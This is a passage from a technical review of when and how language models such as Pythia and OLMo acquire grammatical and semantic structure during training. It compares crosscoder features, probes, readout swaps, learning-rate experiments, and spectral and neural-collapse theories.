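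A single feature's history can be informative even if another run would not find the same feature. If removing a feature for plural nouns, as in the tests by Bayazit and colleagues, has almost no effect on verb agreement at 1 billion training tokens but a large effect at 4 billion, the model has started to use something in that direction. This holds even if a different crosscoder would have split the same information between two features, though the feature's name is less certain than the change in its effect.

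Feature counts need more support, because they depend on dictionary size, the activation rule and the seed. Inaba and colleagues counted bilingual features in separate TopK autoencoders for each checkpoint, so part of a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints could come from the autoencoders. The turning point that Ge and colleagues found is better supported, because each repetition used a new crosscoder. Those repetitions support the overall timing, but not the exact number of features that formed.

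The trend from word endings to grammar also calls for some caution. Features for fragments of words, such as the early one for plural nouns in "-ists", resemble the type that Gerasimov and colleagues found least likely to reappear. Their result comes from a fully trained GPT-2 and may not apply to early checkpoints. Training the crosscoder with several seeds would show whether the early features are consistently about word endings or only in some runs.

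Claims that a concept is absent are the hardest to defend with one dictionary. If a dictionary trained on an early checkpoint has no feature for a concept, it may have failed to capture the concept, split it among other features or described the same space differently. Claims that a list of features for a task is complete have the same problem. Once the concept has been named, a researcher can label examples and train a probe on the early checkpoint, which tests for the concept without depending on how one autoencoder divided the space.

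## When concepts emerge, and why the methods give different dates

To date a concept's emergence, a researcher first has to decide what counts as emergence. One study might look for the checkpoint where a probe first succeeds, and another for the checkpoint where the model starts to predict the right words. For Pythia, published dates for the emergence of meaning range from the first 1% of training to after the first third.

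### Pythia on one clock

Pythia models of every size are trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can place results from different studies on one timeline. A full run has 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to hidden states, as did Bayazit and colleagues. *Learning to Read Out* (He and colleagues, 2026) compares what probes can decode with what the model answers, and follows the readout through training. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares distances between word vectors with human judgments. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) measures how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics,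 and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tracks word endings and the movement of individual word vectors.

| Measure | Model size | Steps | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word endings start to become more probable | 70M, 12B | by about 50 | by 0.1 |
| Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises from about 50% to over 90% | 1B | 60 to 2,000 | 0.13 to 4 |
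| Word categories become decodable from the readout's rows | 160M | 128 to 1,000 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| A probe on hidden states identifies the subject's number with 93% accuracy | 6.9B | 512 | 1.1 |
| The model's own choice between "is" and "are" goes from chance to 100% correct | 6.9B | 512 to 2,000 | 1.1 to 4.2 |
| The readout reorganises | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| Most crosscoder features that form during training begin | 160M, 6.9B | about 1,000 | 2.1 |
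| Hidden states collapse onto a few directions (first spectral phase) | 160M to 12B | up to about 1,430 | up to 3 |
| Preference for correct word endings levels off | 70M, 12B | 500 to 5,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Distances between word vectors stop getting closer to human similarity ratings | 12B | by 10,000 | by 21 |
| Distances between word vectors match grammatical classes best | 12B | about 21,000 | 45 |
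| Individual word vectors settle near their final directions | 70M, 12B | after 48,000 | after 100 |

The early dates are approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 and only one every thousand steps after that.

Some rows give different dates only because one marks the start of a process and another marks its end. Word categories count as decodable once a probe reaches about 55% accuracy (chance is 50%), while the date for human similarity ratings is when the match stops improving. The two results for subject number in the 6.9-billion-parameter model are harder to explain, because at the same checkpoint and on the same sentences, the probe is nearly always right while the model's own predictions are no better than chance.

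### Two changing parts behind every answer

Training changes both the last hidden state h and a token's row w in the readout, so between two checkpoints the token's score changes by:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state, the second from the change in the readout, and the third from the two changing together. A researcher cannot separate these three effects using the scores alone.

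A made-up example in two dimensions shows how a probe can succeed while the model does no better than chance. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (−1, 1) after a singular one. Early in training, the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.1, −0.5). The score for "are" minus the score for "is" is then −0.4 after a plural and −0.6 after a singular, so the model always predicts "is" and is right half the time. A probe that uses the first coordinate is always right. If the difference between the rows later becomes (1, 0), the score differences become 1 and −1, and the model is always right even though its hidden states haven't changed.

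In practice the hidden states would change too. If the plural state has moved to (2, 1), the preference for "are" rises from −0.4 to 2. The change in the hidden state alone accounts for 0.1 of this 2.4 increase, the change in the readout alone for 1.4, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 0.9.

The readout-swap test in *Learning to Read Out* separates the effects of the hidden states and the readout by combining hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In one case, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000 was given "The keys to the cabinet". Its own readout scored "is" higher than "are", but the readout from the end of training scored "are" higher for the same hidden state.

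### Subject number before correct verbs

The main test used 320 prompts of this kind, built from 20 nouns in the singular and plural and eight phrases such as "to the cabinet". The researchers tested each probe only on nouns left out of its training data. At step 512, the probe was 93% accurate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 97% accurate on the one-billion-parameter model, while both models chose the right verb 50% of the time. By step 2,000, the probes and the models were all 100% accurate. Classifiers trained on the words of the prompt, or on random numbers in place of the hidden states, stayed near chance, so the probe's success depended on how the model had represented the nouns.

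The lead may have lasted only a few hundred steps, because the models' answers had already improved at the next checkpoint, step 1,000.

A slow readout also cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers tried readouts from other intermediate checkpoints on the hidden states of the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 512, and the best scored 49%. The hidden states already separated singular from plural along one direction, but none of these readouts used that direction to choose between "is" and "are". The hidden states probably had to change before the model could answer correctly.

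Applying the readout from the end of training to the one-billion-parameter model's hidden states from step 1,000 raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. In case the model's coordinates had rotated during training, the researchers then rotated the final readout to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 57%. The gain therefore depended on the final readout's original orientation, and it is weak evidence that the early hidden states lacked only a better readout.

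The probe did not lead the model in the same way on every task. For the choice between "herself" and "himself", the probe scored 63% at step 512 and 85% at step 2,000, while the model went from 48% to 90%, so the two improved together. For a task about who receives an object in a short story, a probe scored 92% before the model had any training, so we can't infer much about learning from its early lead.

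In some sentences, the gap between the probe and the model's output never closed. For example, the verb that follows "The author that admires the senators" should agree with "author". At step 512, a probe on the one-billion-parameter model was already perfect on such sentences, but the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in only 22% of them, and in only 79% at the end of training. The final 6.9-billion-parameter model did so in 75% of them, but the right verb was never its most likely next word.

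For ordinary text, a later readout did help. On Wikipedia passages in nine languages, pairing the one-billion-parameter model's earlier hidden states with its readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. A fall of 1.50 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 4.5 times as much probability.

But only 2.3% of these predictions were in English, which makes up nearly all of Pythia's training text. For English alone, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the readout from step 1,000 made the step-256 predictions worse. A large lag in the readout seems to occur mainly in languages that are rare in the training text.

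### A dictionary for the readout

The researchers followed the readout itself by fitting a crosscoder to its rows. This works like a crosscoder for hidden states, except that the input is one token's row at each of 32 checkpoints. Each feature stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. When a hidden state moves along that direction, the scores of all these tokens change together. The method needs only the saved weights and covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in a sample of text.

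The dictionaries fitted to three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B had 24,576 or 32,768 features and explained 81 to 92% of the variance in the rows. Only about 1 to 2% of the features were active for each row.

They then calculated six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how much the decoder norms changed and how far the feature directions rotated. They took the geometric mean of the six, which is high only when all of them are fairly high. In all three Pythia models, this mean peaked most clearly between steps 512 and about 1,600.

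To test whether the six measures could line up this well by chance, each one was shifted along the timeline by a different random amount and the score was recalculated, 200 times in all. The p-value was 0.005 for the two smaller Pythia models and 0.04 for the largest. Of 21 Pythia dictionaries with different seeds and settings, 20 gave the same window. The result is least secure for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where only 222 of 400 random resamples of the features gave this window and 134 gave one between steps 9,000 and 28,000.

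In Pythia, few features reach their greatest strength in this window. Many peak between steps 16 and 128, then weaken around the time of the reorganisation. This pattern depends partly on which checkpoints go into the dictionary. In the main dictionary for the one-billion-parameter model, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%. Ge and colleagues also found features that were present from the start and then faded. Their crosscoders included the earliest checkpoints, so their count may be sensitive to the same choice.

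The evidence is weaker for OLMo-2-7B. The score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, with a p-value of 0.12, so the measures may have lined up by chance. The peak came about 1 to 3% of the way through OLMo's first training stage, not far from the 0.4 to 1.1% in Pythia. But OLMo trains on about 4.2 million tokens per step, so it had seen roughly 38 to 120 billion tokens by then, about 35 times as many as Pythia. If the reorganisation is real in both models, the number of training tokens does not determine when it happens.

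The dictionary shows when the rows changed but not what they came to represent, so the researchers trained probes on the rows themselves, using 35 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words into classes such as animals, foods and verbs of motion. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. Nineteen categories became decodable at step 256, and all 35 were decodable by step 1,000. In the one-billion-parameter model, the last category became decodable at step 2,000.

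Some of the probes' earliest success may reflect word frequency. A classifier that used only features such as a token's frequency and length predicted some categories well early in training, and the probes' median accuracy exceeded this baseline only from step 512. The probes could also benefit from having "dog" in their training data and "Dog" in the test set. Keeping all forms of a word together in either the training or the test set lowered the final median accuracy to 84% and left one category undecodable throughout, but hardly changed when the others became decodable.

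### Changing the date by changing the learning rate

The best evidence that the readout affects these dates comes from an experiment that changed the training itself. The researchers trained small, 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, the normal rate, or four times it.

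The readout developed earlier in runs where it was faster. The median feature in its dictionary peaked at step 128 in the slowest run, step 64 in the normal run and step 32 in the fastest. In the slowest run, replacing the step 256 readout with the one from step 512 lowered the loss on step 256 hidden states by 0.91 nats. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best on its hidden states.

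The researchers also compared a probe with the model's own predictions on a simple property, how common the next token is. The gap between them was larger when the readout learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs and by step 2,048 in the slow one.

At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 below the slowest run's. By the end, all the losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. A researcher who judged the models by their early outputs could conclude that one had learned much more than another, although they ended up about equally good.

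Pythia's learning rate rises from zero until step 1,430, which falls within the window of reorganisation, so this warmup might have caused the timing. In a fourth run with half the usual warmup, however, features peaked at the same median step as in the normal run.

These were single runs of very small models. The readout holds about 42% of their parameters, compared with about 10% in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, so its learning rate may matter less at larger sizes. The researchers also did not test agreement or any other semantic concept in these runs. The experiment shows that the readout's learning rate can affect when outputs catch up with probes, but not how much of the delay in Pythia's verb choices this rate explains.

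### Words settle in relation to one another first

Papadimitriou and Prince studied word vectors in larger models, across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. They focused on the input embeddings, which represent tokens before the first layer, and found similar results for the readout.

Their method, representational similarity analysis, measures how well the distances between words in one source match those in another. One source was SimLex, 999 word pairs that 500 people rated for similarity. In Pythia, the match between these ratings and the model's vectors reached about its final level within 10,000 steps. For grammar, they built artificial distances, for example by giving two words a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if they didn't. The match with parts of speech and with classes of verbs peaked at about 15% of training and then fell slightly. In OLMo,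 the match with parts of speech rose sharply early on and then kept rising.

The vectors continued to move well beyond step 20,000. Between then and the end of training, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The distinction between singular and plural therefore emerges at different times for different nouns. A probe can detect it for common nouns at step 512, but the model is still learning how rare nouns relate to their plurals tens of thousands of steps later.

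Word frequency strongly affected the timing. The vectors of the 100 most common words settled first and lost all trace of their random starting arrangement, while those of less common words kept some of it to the end. Papadimitriou and Prince note that they can't fully separate frequency from other influences, since grammatical words such as "the" are also among the most common.

The latest date in the table comes from a different way of measuring stability. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between a word's vector at each checkpoint and its vector at the end of training. In the Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion parameters, this similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion. In OLMo 3, it followed a similar trend and levelled off at about 2 trillion tokens.

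This measure shows when word vectors stop moving, which is different from when they acquire meaning. If a single rotation turned every vector by 60 degrees between some checkpoint and the end of training, each word's vector at that checkpoint would have a similarity of only 0.5 to its final vector, but the distances between words would already match their final values. The measure also has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned. The early match with human ratings is therefore compatible with the late plateau, since the relative positions of words can settle long before their vectors stop moving.

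Shirin Abkenar and colleagues studied word endings by comparing the probabilities of continuations such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The probability of the correct form began to climb by about 100 million training tokens. The preference for correct forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, when correct forms were about 30 to 35 times as probable as incorrect ones. Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word endings before meaning.

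The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because it measures word endings by their probabilities and meaning by the movement of vectors. The early rise in the probability of correct endings is also weak evidence of grammar. A model that had learned only which words are common would give "books" a higher probability than an untrained model does. This would explain how the rise could come at about step 50 when the larger Pythia models still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance at step 512.

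### Three phases in the shape of the hidden states

Li and colleagues applied spectral analysis to the hidden states of trained models instead of to a table of the training text. They ran 15,000 passages through each checkpoint and took the last layer's hidden state for the last token of each. They then measured how much the hidden states varied along each of their principal directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is:

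exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank falls to about 2.6.

In Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank dropped quickly while the learning rate was rising, then doubled or tripled, and then shrank again as variance became more concentrated in the leading directions. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in intermediate layers and in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest OLMo-2 model they studied, with 7 billion parameters, later showed signs of further expansion and contraction.

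The phases coincided with different kinds of improvement. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short sequences in its training text, most closely near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia learned the frequencies of single tokens and pairs within about 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues mostly studied sequences of four tokens or longer, so the two findings are consistent if the model learns pairs first and longer sequences afterwards.

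None of this shows when a particular concept emerges. The effective rank could stay the same while the model replaced one distinction with another, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They also found that the leading directions hold little of what a model needs for some tasks. When they kept only the ten leading directions in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%.

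### Do concepts arrive in order of singular value?

According to the spectral theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, a model learns each singular dimension at a time inversely proportional to its singular value, so concepts should emerge one after another. Ge and colleagues found that most features that form during training begin forming near step 1,000. These results appear to conflict, but features that begin forming at about the same time could still emerge in sequence.

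One reason is the spacing of the checkpoints. Suppose three dimensions have singular values of 4, 3 and 2, and the model learns the largest at step 600. With a constant learning rate, it would learn the others at steps 800 and 1,200. But Pythia's learning rate rises steadily until step 1,430, so the total amount of learning by a given step grows with the square of the step number. The model would then learn the three dimensions at steps 600, 693 and 849. These all fall between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, so the dimensions would seem to appear together. Even dimensions whose singular values differ by a factor of almost four could be learned within this gap.

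This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Pythia's optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of the updates separately for each parameter, which could change both the dates and their order. The theory also predicts that a model learns dimensions with small singular values much later, and real text has many of these. Ge and colleagues did find some later development, such as induction features after step 10,000, but a table of which tokens follow which contexts does not explain how a model learns to continue a repeated sequence.

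A single feature, such as one for plural nouns, may also combine many singular dimensions, so it need not begin at the time predicted for any one of them. Some broad distinctions may have emerged before the features did. Word categories became decodable from the readout's rows between steps 128 and 1,000, and features for individual tokens existed from the start, so a model could learn to separate broad classes of words by rearranging the features it already had. A crosscoder could also miss a feature that is still weak. Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders fitted to checkpoints far apart in training had more features that never activated and somewhat worse reconstructions.

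A few results do point towards the predicted order. In the Pythia models, the ten leading directions of the readout moved most just before step 256 or 512, depending on the model, and the leading 50 moved most one checkpoint later. This would be expected if the largest dimensions settle first, but the difference is only one checkpoint. The directions also come from the readout itself, and their movement doesn't show which concepts they carry.

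In the theory, a dimension's early growth rate depends on the square root of the product of the learning rates of the readout and the hidden states. Making the readout learn four times as fast should therefore double the growth rate and halve the time a dimension takes to appear. In the experiment with different learning rates, each fourfold increase did halve the step at which the median feature peaked in the small models. This is only a hint, because the checkpoints were spaced by factors of two and the data could not have distinguished halving from a somewhat larger or smaller effect.

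For cross-entropy loss, Li and colleagues proved that each singular value of the learned matrices in a simplified linear model grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so directions that are already strong tend to gain more. Their model also learns to separate frequent tokens before rare ones. The proof replaces the loss with a linear approximation and assumes that learning from one example does not affect the predictions for another. It supports the view that strong directions develop first, but does not show that these are the directions of the support matrix.

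Frequency complicates any test of the theory, because a distinction's singular value depends on how many examples it has as well as how broad it is. Rare nouns move towards their plurals late, but this fits the theory only because those nouns are infrequent, since the distinction between singular and plural is as broad for rare nouns as for common ones.

A researcher could test this directly by computing the leading singular vectors of a sample of Pythia's public training text, then measuring how strongly the hidden states and the readout express each one at every checkpoint. The test would need a table of frequencies as well as the support matrix, because frequencies dominate early training. It would also need new checkpoints between steps 512 and 2,000, so the researcher would have to repeat the first part of Pythia's training, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did for BERT. If the strengths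 rose in order of singular value while crosscoder features on the same checkpoints began together, both findings would be correct. If the strengths also rose together, the predicted order would not hold for these models.

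## Whether any of the methods explains why meaning emerges

Zhao and Thrampoulidis contrast their derivation from the training objective with probing and dictionary learning, which they call "post-hoc" analyses. The contrast implies that a probe or a dictionary can describe what a model has learned but can't explain why. A defender of these methods can reply that checkpoint histories show how the structure developed, and that ablations, which remove part of a hidden state, show what the structure does.

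### Deriving, locating and removing

A derivation from the training objective would show that any model that predicts English well has to distinguish singular nouns from plural ones, such as "teacher" from "teachers", because plurals follow contexts like "several of the" and singulars almost never do. A probe, by contrast, locates the distinction in one model, at a given layer and checkpoint. An ablation tests whether that model's choice between "is" and "are" depends on that distinction.

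The derivation may hold for a simplified model but not for a transformer. The probe may have found a distinction that the model does not use, and the ablation does not explain why training produced the distinction.

Ablations provide causal evidence about a model's behaviour, but not about its training. When Bayazit and colleagues removed crosscoder features at several checkpoints, they learned which features the model relied on at each stage. To find out why training produced those features, a researcher has to change the text or the training procedure and train again. The experiment that sped up and slowed down the readout's learning did this, using probes and dictionaries to measure the effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis, by contrast, took singular vectors from the readout of an already trained GPT-2. Whether a study is post-hoc therefore depends more on its design than on which method it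 uses.

The spectral account still has an advantage because it predicts how the vectors would change if the text were different, but the prediction depends on a property that long texts mostly lack.

### Contexts that never repeat

The spectral account relies on contexts that share several next tokens. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" might precede "beaches" in one document and "restaurants" in another. But a context of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training text usually contains only one next token for it.

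In the earlier example, "dog" and "trout" had similar vectors because both could follow "The organism that can move is". Suppose that each sentence now comes at the end of a long passage that occurs only once. The shared column of the centred support matrix then splits into one column for "dog" and another for "trout", which removes the link between the words. If each of the four words has one such context, the matrix contains 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 everywhere else. Its three nonzero singular values all equal 1, and every word vector is 1.41 from every other, so "dog" is no closer to "trout" than to "oak".

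Unequal word frequencies would make the singular values differ, but the leading dimensions would then reflect frequency rather than meaning, as in the experiment with common and rare digits.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis wrote in 2025 that such balanced data never occurs in next-token prediction, because short beginnings recur. In TinyStories, for example, more than half of the passages begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of these. But in *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Thrampoulidis and colleagues take the objection more seriously. The first ten or so tokens are a tiny part of a passage of thousands, and nobody knows whether these short contexts are enough to start semantic structure forming or have a negligible effect.

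### Neural collapse

The equal spacing in the four-word example is a case of neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. They found it in image classifiers trained well beyond the point where they stop making errors on the training data. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four parts:

- The vectors for all images of a class converge to a single point.
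- After subtraction of the overall average, the class points have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- The classifier's row for each class points in the same direction as the class point.
- The classifier's decision amounts to choosing the nearest class point.

With K classes, the cosine between any two class points is −1/(K − 1), the widest separation that K vectors can all have from one another. Cars are therefore as far from trucks as from dogs. The loss depends only on how far the correct label's score exceeds the others, so keeping cars near trucks does not lower it.

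In a language model, each token is a class, and every context that precedes it is an example of that class. Complete collapse would give all the contexts before "dog" the same vector, which would retain no other information about them.

The average cosine is a poor test for collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that any K vectors of equal length whose mean is zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1). If "dog" and "trout" are at one point and "tulip" and "oak" are at the opposite point, the average over the six pairs is −1/3, the same as if all four words were equally spaced, even though this arrangement separates animals from plants perfectly. To test for collapse, a researcher has to check whether the individual cosines are equal.

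Ordinary language modelling violates every condition under which researchers expect neural collapse. There are far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, similar contexts have different continuations, and training stops long before the loss nears zero. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers on TinyStories to see how far they would collapse anyway. Larger models and longer runs came closer to collapse but did not reach it. The vectors for contexts with the same next token became more alike, and the average vectors for different next tokens spread out more evenly, but the readout's rows did not align more closely with those averages.

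### Three languages with one label per context

Zhao and colleagues tested whether semantic structure can develop when every context has exactly one label. In their simplest artificial language, each of 800 samples consists of a unique ID number, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", each of which combines one of two colours with one of four shapes. Each colour and shape appears in the input only as one of three variants, never as plain "red" or "circle". The labels contain no information that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

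They trained transformers with 1 to 8 layers and 4 to 64 dimensions for 10,000 passes through the data. At each stage, they calculated the inner product of the last-layer vectors for every pair of samples and compared the results with two ideal tables. The semantic table counts shared attributes, so a red circle scores 2 with another red circle, 1 with a red square and 0 with a blue star. The collapsed table contains 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for all other pairs.

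After 30 passes, the largest model's vectors correlated strongly with the semantic table, and in some models the correlation came close to 1. This correlation then fell, while the correlation with the collapsed table kept rising. Both phases were more pronounced in larger models, so the semantic phase did not occur because the models had too few dimensions to keep the labels apart.

Even a completely collapsed model would have a correlation of 0.71 with the semantic table, because samples with the same label also share both attributes. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels. The semantic similarity still rose early and declined later, which is much better evidence that the early vectors represented colour and shape.

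The second language imitates simple sentences. The categories of the subject and the verb together determine which objects can come last, much as "The cat devoured the" suggests "tuna" rather than "cookie". In the third language, brackets mark a tree structure, and the category of the last word depends on another word, chosen by its position in the tree rather than in the sequence. Both languages produced an early semantic phase that later weakened.

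In the third language, the semantic groups remained faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models. Some of these models had only eight dimensions, which can hold at most nine equally spaced vectors, so the language's 16 labels could not all be equally spaced.

### Where the early structure comes from

The original spectral theory, with its free context vectors, can't account for the semantic phase. Zhao and colleagues propose a model in which a context's vector is the sum of its tokens' vectors, scaled to length 1. This model ignores word order and has no attention, but in simulations it went through the same two phases.

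This happens because samples share some tokens but not others. Each colour or shape occurs in many samples, which all adjust its vector during training, while an ID occurs in only one. The colour and shape vectors therefore change fastest at first, and the representations of samples that share a colour or shape move together.

Zhao and colleagues proved a version of this for the first step of gradient descent. They fixed the readout W in the collapsed arrangement and assumed that the model starts with nearly uniform predictions. Apart from a small error, the change in the context vectors is then proportional to:

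W(I + mBᵀB)

The result has one column per label. Here m is the number of samples per label, I is the identity matrix, and BᵀB gives the number of attributes each pair of labels shares.

One simulation used five samples per label (m = 5). In it, a red circle moves towards the readout row for "red circle" with a weight of 11, towards the rows for the four labels that share one attribute with it with a weight of 5 each, and towards the other three with a weight of 0. The change for a red circle has a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the change for a red square, −0.10 with the change for a blue circle, and −0.70 with the change for a blue square.

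Colour has more influence than shape because each colour covers four labels and each shape only two. As in the spectral account, the matrix has larger singular values for broader distinctions. They are 21 for the colour contrast, 11 for each of three contrasts between shapes, and 1 for each of the other three. Equal spacing would require all seven values to be the same, so the first step favours semantic structure over collapse.

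This explanation still relies on co-occurrence. In the first step, the change in the token vectors is proportional to a centred table of how often each token occurs with each label. A red circle and a red square never have the same label, but "dark red" occurs with all four red labels, so parts of contexts can be connected through shared labels even when the whole contexts are not. The objection therefore counts against the version of the spectral theory with free context vectors, but much less against the general idea that meaning comes from co-occurrence. The new model also gives a vector to any new combination of known tokens, whereas a theory with free vectors has none for a context outside the training text.

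Zhao and colleagues also proved that if gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss, the context vectors collapse. The collapse depends on scaling the vectors to length 1, which stands in for the normalisation that transformers apply before the readout. Without the scaling, the semantic structure remains even at the end of training, so having one label per context is not enough to cause collapse.

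### What happens in real language models

The experiments show that a model can learn semantic structure without repeated contexts, but not that real language models learn it this way. The small transformers saw the same samples 10,000 times, whereas developers usually train large models for at most a few passes over the data. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the two phases would occur with text that the model sees only once. The contexts were also short. Colour and shape were exactly what the model needed to predict the label, so the experiments provide little evidence about distinctions that help prediction only slightly.

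Abrahao looked for signs of collapse in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The method groups tokens into ten categories by clustering the average hidden state that precedes each token, then divides the total variance of the hidden states into three parts. In every model but one, 79 to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. Complete collapse would reduce this share to zero. Differences between categories accounted for only 4 to 12%.

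Pythia partly followed the pattern seen in the artificial languages. The share of variance between categories rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15 to 21% within the first 1,000 steps, and fell to 5 to 7% by the middle of training. But in four of the six model sizes it then grew again, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The decline also differed in that contexts with the same label became more alike in the artificial languages as the semantic structure faded, while in Pythia the share of variance between contexts with the same next token increased.

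The comparison is loose because Abrahao's categories come from clustering and only partly match parts of speech. Abrahao also measured the second-to-last layer, while neural collapse concerns the last one. Zhao and colleagues found that semantic structure can persist longer in earlier layers.

Abrahao argues that the remaining variance stores information about the context, and proved a lower limit for a category of two tokens, such as "is" and "are":

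D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

D is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean, and q is the average probability of "are" when the choice is between these two words. I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is the largest allowed distance between the two readout rows. If "are" has a probability of 90% in half of the contexts and 10% in the other half, I is 0.37 nats and D must be at least 1.47/R².

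This limit rules out a model in which all contexts before "is" or "are" share one vector, but not the collapse that Zhao and colleagues studied. A model with one vector for "is" contexts and a distant one for "are" contexts would easily satisfy the limit. The measured variance is better evidence that real models don't collapse in that way. A simple reason they don't is that most contexts allow several continuations, and a good model has to represent their probabilities as well as the token that came next.

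### Theories that start from concepts

Another group of theories assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and asks what form a model would give them. In the theory by Jiang and colleagues, a context affects the next token only through the yes-or-no concepts it settles. Besides the result about gradient descent, they proved that concepts become linear if the odds for a concept do not depend on the other concepts. Take the contexts that leave gender open and suppose that the log odds of female against male always equal g. A model that has learned these odds satisfies:

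h · (w(queen) − w(king)) = g = h · (w(woman) − w(man))

This holds for the hidden state h of every such context, so the two differences between readout rows must be identical within the space that these hidden states span. They may still differ in other directions.

The condition holds if all concepts are independent, but it can easily fail in real text, where the ratio of queens to kings may be lower than the ratio of women to men. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language, so they turned to gradient descent.

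The full theory also requires a separate token for every combination of concepts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could cover only 15 yes-or-no concepts, because 16 have 65,536 combinations. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the directions for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, and the linear structure remained when Jiang and colleagues left out some combinations. In LLaMA-2, they compared the hidden states for French sentences and their Spanish translations. The difference aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated concepts, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

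Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relax several of these assumptions. Their concepts can have more than two values and depend on one another in any way, and different combinations of concepts can produce the same text. They derive that the last hidden state for a context x is approximately:

h ≈ A[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

Each c is a complete combination of concept values. If number and tense were the only concepts, there would be four combinations, such as "plural and past". The matrix A mixes the combinations' log probabilities into the hidden state, and b is a constant vector.

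If two contexts differ only in grammatical number, their hidden states differ along a direction that number determines. A linear probe can then separate them, and its score estimates the log odds of plural against singular. This result is the most direct theoretical justification for linear probes so far.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. The approximation becomes accurate only as the context and the next token together come close to determining every concept, which brings back much of the requirement that Liu and colleagues relaxed. The result also requires a set of tokens that imply nearly the same concepts but have readout rows that differ in many independent directions.

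A further assumption is that, once the hidden concepts are known, the context provides no other information about the next token. So for the concepts to predict "Potter" after "Harry", they would have to include which Harry the text is about. The mathematics applies to any hidden variables that satisfy the assumptions, whether or not a person would recognise them as concepts.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities of the next token, which avoids the objection about contexts that never repeat. A context that occurs only once in the training text has many possible continuations, but the text contains just one of them, and the theory doesn't explain how a model infers the others. Zhao and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing how contexts with shared words can come to have similar vectors.

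To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used the 27 concepts from the earlier work on LLaMA-2. For each concept, they compared the average difference between paired words with the weights of a probe trained on the same pairs. In both LLaMA-2 and Pythia, each probe aligned much more with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test, because a probe trained to separate two groups will usually point roughly from one group's average to the other's. Directions for unrelated concepts also tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

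Lee and colleagues point out that the theory by Jiang and colleagues concerns the last hidden state. The other theory does too, so neither justifies linear probes in the middle layers.

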